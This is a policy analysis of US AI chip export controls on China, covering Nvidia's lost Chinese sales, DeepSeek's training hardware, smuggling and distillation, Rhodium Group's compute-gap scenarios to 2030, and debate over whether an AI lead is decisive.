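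In late November 2026, Emily Harding of CSIS told Bloomberg that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back its domestic industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*. She said that firms in China had acquired some leading technology, which they now used and imitated. Nvidia sold too few H200s in China for them to be evidence of this. The weakened chips are better evidence, because Nvidia sold them there for most of the period from 2022 to early 2025 and Huawei still grew. But if sales do little to hold back the Chinese industry, stopping them should do little to help it, so Harding's point also counts against the claim that the bans created a rival.

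### Who closed Nvidia's market

Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market was 95% before the controls, 50% in May 2025 and zero that October. These are his own figures, but nobody seriously disputes that the share fell.

US rules caused most of the first fall by leaving Nvidia to compete using products it had deliberately made worse. Beijing had been encouraging companies to buy Chinese products for years without much effect on Nvidia.

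The fall to zero had two stages. In April 2025, the American licence requirement for the H20 was enough to stop legal sales. Nvidia first estimated the resulting charge at $5.5 billion, the figure Tom's Hardware gives, but recorded $4.5 billion in its accounts. AMD, its main American competitor, lost $800 million in sales. Once Washington relented that summer, China became the main obstacle. By October, when Bertrand cited the zero figure, Beijing's ban would have kept Nvidia from regaining its market even if Washington had lifted every restriction on the H20.

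The United States started Nvidia's decline in China, and China has done more to prolong it. No one has calculated how much of the loss each government caused, and a precise split may be impossible if Beijing's limits were partly a response to Washington's.

Nvidia has now stopped trying to sell the H200 in China. In April 2026 Lutnick confirmed that the company had still earned nothing from the chip there. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company would ship no more of its licensed Hopper chips to China. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

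Nvidia still earns money from Chinese demand when Chinese developers rent computing time abroad, because the data centres' owners have to buy the chips from Nvidia. These sales count towards Singapore or Malaysia, not China. The November 2026 rule on remote access may therefore cost the company more than the end of the H200 does.

### What it cost the United States

Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, or at most about $7 billion of the $27 billion the company took in during the year to January 2022. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026, or almost $9 billion a week.

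The fairer comparison is with what Nvidia could have earned in China today. In August 2025 Huang put that at $50 billion a year, growing by about half annually. If he was right, the lost sales would now equal about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue. This probably overstates the damage, because Nvidia has struggled to meet demand elsewhere. The Institute for Progress calculates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s, which use the same memory, if memory makers cannot raise their output. While that shortage lasts, Nvidia can use parts that would have gone into chips for China to make chips for other customers.

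Opponents of the controls also argue that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. This hardly applies to Nvidia, which returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter and spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research.

It applies better to smaller companies. ITIF's example is Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing equipment that lost Huawei as a customer. Japan did not impose the same restrictions, so Huawei turned to Teradyne's Japanese rival, Advantest, whose share of the world market rose from 43% in 2020 to 58% in 2024. Teradyne's revenue fell by $1 billion between 2021 and 2023, and it cut its research spending in real terms. Other factors also affect sales of testing equipment, but the case shows how a control can hurt an American company without depriving China of anything.

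ITIF estimates that Huawei's American suppliers lost at least $33 billion between 2021 and 2024. Before the sanctions, those suppliers received about a third of Huawei's operating costs. Balbontin assumed that they received 15% afterwards, which was cautious because anecdotal evidence pointed to 5% to 10%. He then calculated the loss under four scenarios, combining two assumptions about Huawei's sales (they followed their actual course or grew like those of its Western competitors) with two about its American suppliers (Huawei kept them or was already planning to drop them all by 2027). The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions, and it is not direct evidence about AI chips because it covers everything from phone parts to software.

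Surveys suggest that the costs go beyond Huawei's suppliers. Imran Khalid's opinion piece *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a US-China Business Council poll of members waiting for export licences, 82% of whom said that a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds* (Seth, 2026) reports that an earlier council survey also found lost sales, though that survey covered tariffs as well. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, and most of the goods in question are not AI chips. The 82% figure still helps show where controls harm American business most for the least effect, because a buyer with another supplier loses little. Buyers of advanced AI chips are in a different position because their main alternative, Huawei, cannot make enough.

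Nvidia's larger loss may come later. If Castro is right about programmers who learn Huawei's tools, their companies may not return to Nvidia even if both governments allow it. Huawei could also start to compete with Nvidia abroad, but it would first need chips to spare.

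## Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Bertrand's case that the controls failed to slow Chinese AI rests mainly on two DeepSeek models, V3 from December 2024 and V4 from April 2026. The strength of this evidence depends on which chips DeepSeek used to train them.

### The chips behind V3 and V4

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The run took 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.58 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Bertrand and others put this figure at about $5.5 million. It leaves out salaries and, as the report acknowledges, all the earlier research and trial runs. Research took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so the omission is probably large. The final run was still cheap, but a new company could not have built V3 for that sum.

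The 2022 rule allowed the H800, so supporters of the controls treat V3 as evidence of a loophole. DeepSeek's engineers compensated for the chip's slower links by having the chips exchange data while they calculated. Bertrand was right that they had overcome an American restriction, though a mild one. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company calculated that the largest version of V4 needs only one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion calculations a second, and that anything more brings diminishing returns. Limiting link speed is therefore a weak way to hold back such a model, and Washington had already dropped its limit in 2023.

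Gregory Allen told the House science committee that he saw "some merit" in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency proved the controls had failed, but he thought it wrong to conclude that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips.

Bertrand claimed much more about V4, saying that it had no dependency on CUDA and ran entirely on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's report contradicts him on CUDA. The company tested its method of spreading the model across many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei's Ascend hardware, and the code it released for this method was written for CUDA. The report gives the amount of training data and the learning rate, but it does not name the chips used for training.

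DeepSeek evidently wrote at least some of its training code for Nvidia hardware. It describes dividing the backward pass among "SMs", or streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's name for the units inside its chips. The backward pass, in which a program works out how to adjust each parameter, happens only in training.

US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips, though reporters could not establish how the officials got this information. Chris McGuire repeats the allegation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and finds it notable that DeepSeek disclosed which chips it used for V3 but not for V4.

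Huawei's chips have since done more of the work. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that in June 2026 a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train V4. Post-training refines an existing model, and DeepSeek had already done the initial training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) described that plan as a step beyond inference, until then DeepSeek's main use for Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives 2027 as the likely year. Bertrand was at least a year early when he wrote that China had just shown it could build frontier models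 "on entirely domestic silicon".

Bertrand was closer to the truth about inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips, and said it had proved in its own operations that the chips could do this to the highest standard. Chu (2026) reported this for the state-run Global Times in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

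DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he has since told investors that training on more domestic chips is a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for it in late 2026 at the earliest. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also called access to chips their main constraint. These complaints deserve some weight because they embarrass a government that promotes self-reliance. Huawei's Xu Zhijun has thanked the United States for its pressure, but his company sells chips that the others have to buy.

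When DeepSeek released V4, it admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the Pro version to most customers. A model's test scores do not measure this kind of delay.

### How Chinese models stay close with less compute

The best Chinese models are a few months behind the American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. In October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

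Even these figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Comparisons of released models also omit any that American companies keep for their own use. Bertrand called DeepSeek's V4 competitive with GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek said its reasoning fell slightly short of the older GPT-5.4 and put it about three to six months behind the frontier.

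A lag of this size is still small compared with the compute gap, which Rhodium Group expects to be six- or sevenfold in 2027 unless Washington enforces much tighter rules. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, is surprised that the leading closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their makers have. He also writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

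Efficiency accounts for some of this. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them for each fragment of text. When it handles a million fragments at once, it does 27% as many calculations for each new fragment as DeepSeek's previous model and uses 10% as much working memory. McGuire accepts that these are real achievements. But American companies make similar gains, can read about DeepSeek's, and can apply both to many more chips, so efficiency doesn't remove the advantage of having more chips.

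Chinese developers also learn from American models by distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The Council on Foreign Relations cites allegations of more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic and OpenAI say, Chinese models could stay close behind American ones regardless of chip sales, but they would have trouble overtaking them.

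The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disputes that explanation. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, and for two months no Chinese model stood out. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on a coding test, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. This is a good argument against the view that Chinese progress is all copying, though it does not rule out distillation that took place before the defences were strengthened or that got past them.

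Smuggling may be the most important reason that Chinese companies have more compute than the export controls were meant to allow. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Some of their evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much value in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia is an import from Taiwan in China's figures but an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, make up part of the difference. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones.

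Other Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad instead of smuggling them. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping this trade after Kimi K3 drew attention to it. The November rule now restricts it. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

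Bertrand can fairly count smuggled and rented chips as failures of the policy, since they show that the controls are easy to evade. But those chips are all American, so they are also evidence that China's leading developers could not yet do without Nvidia. McGuire believes that the controls helped create an American lead of about seven months, and that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. Neither his forecast nor Bertrand's has been tested. Nobody knows how much of the present lead comes from the controls rather than from American companies' greater spending. Tighter rules on chips also would not stop distillation or make Chinese engineers less efficient.

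### What tighter controls would do by 2030

Rhodium Group has estimated how the compute gap would change under two policies. Under the looser one, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the tighter one, it enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s. The estimated gap by 2030 depends heavily on how fast China's own chip production grows.

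| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Tighter controls | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Tighter controls double the US lead over China in 2027, from 6x to 12x. They also leave the United States further ahead in 2030 if Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy.

Bertrand would object that Chinese chip production won't grow at the same speed under both policies, because tighter controls push China to build more chips. But if the controls cause all of the faster growth, so that production grows fast under tight controls and slowly under loose ones, the table shows a 5x gap in 2030 either way. With tight controls, the United States would have had a larger advantage in 2027 and lost nothing by 2030. The controls would backfire by 2030 only if they sped up Chinese production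 by more than the whole difference between Rhodium's two cases.

The years after 2030 look better for Bertrand's argument. Under tight controls and fast growth, the American lead in compute shrinks from 12x to 5x in three years, so Chinese compute grows about a third faster each year than American compute. At that pace, China would catch up around 2036. Under loose controls and slow growth, the lead shrinks only from 7x to 5x, and China would not catch up until the mid-2040s. China would also own its chips in the first case, while in the second it would rent many of them from American companies, and Washington could order those companies to cut off access. These are simple extrapolations from scenarios that end in 2030, but they show how controls could work for several years and still leave China stronger in the end.

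Rhodium's two scenarios differ in their rules on rented compute as well as chip sales, so they do not isolate the effect of chip sales. Both assume that Washington closes off smuggling and unregulated renting, which makes even the looser policy stricter in some ways than what existed before November 2026. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two.

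The Institute for Progress, which favours the controls, comes closer to isolating the effect of chip sales. It estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all exports and nobody smuggled any chips. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell that Washington has not licensed, the ratio would fall below four. These ratios count only one year's additions, so they are not comparable with Rhodium's, but the size of the drop suggests that sales of a good chip would matter a lot, at least in the short run.

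### Whether a delay is worth having

A few years' lead in compute matters much more if AI is about to speed up its own development, because the side with more chips could run more of the research. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the first country to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain "a decisive strategic advantage", so the time for controls was "now—not later". Anthropic competes with free Chinese models, so it would benefit commercially from controls that hold them back.

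Rhodium describes a second argument that does not depend on wanting American dominance. Some people who expect AI to build its own successors think this is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, but that the United States can do so only if China has to as well. They think the lead gives the United States time to be careful. Bertrand's complaint that talk of a race crowds out cooperation partly answers this argument, but his objection to one country ruling the others does not.

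His main reply is that artificial general intelligence is far off. The multiplication failures he cited in April 2026 were weak evidence even then, because a model that can write and run a program can multiply numbers of any length exactly. By November, dozens of Anthropic's AI agents working under one researcher had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days.

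METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a more systematic measure. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures are hard to reconcile with Bertrand's comparison to a six-year-old, although most of the tasks involve software and the results do not mean that a model can do any 27-hour job.

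If Chinese models follow the same trend, Kimi's 93-day lag would mean that it could handle tasks only a little over half as long as the best American model could. With a six-month lag, it could handle tasks less than a third as long.

Bertrand also points to the frustrating customer-service bots of airlines and banks. He says they all use current frontier models but gives no source, and a company may well choose a cheaper model or prevent its bot from changing a booking. The bots do illustrate how slowly organisations put a new technology to good use.

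Better evidence for Bertrand comes from testing models on AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Rhodium likewise says that models cannot yet build their successors without people, though it thinks this may be getting close. Bertrand's claim that this had "no chance of happening anytime soon" looks much less likely to hold than it did in April, but nobody has shown that it is about to happen.

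AGI might not give anyone a decisive lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the assumption that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) goes further, arguing that the race is not worth running. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, like Bertrand, compares AI to electricity, which made some inventors rich but left the balance of power much as it was. But the post's comparison applies only if AI is no more important than electricity, which is the point the two sides dispute.

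If advantages do spread gradually, how widely a country uses AI matters most. Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this the more important competition. He notes that V4 costs at most a quarter as much as its American rivals, and that people download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. DeepSeek's chip shortage matters less here because anyone with suitable hardware can run V4 without the company's help. A delay of a few months at the frontier would do little to stop Chinese models from spreading.

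In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS study, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would keep targeted restrictions and pair them with sustained investment in American innovation. Supporters of the controls who expect AI to start improving itself within a few years could accept his conclusion, because they need the lead to last only that long. If they are wrong about the timing, the lead may shrink before it brings the advantage they expect.
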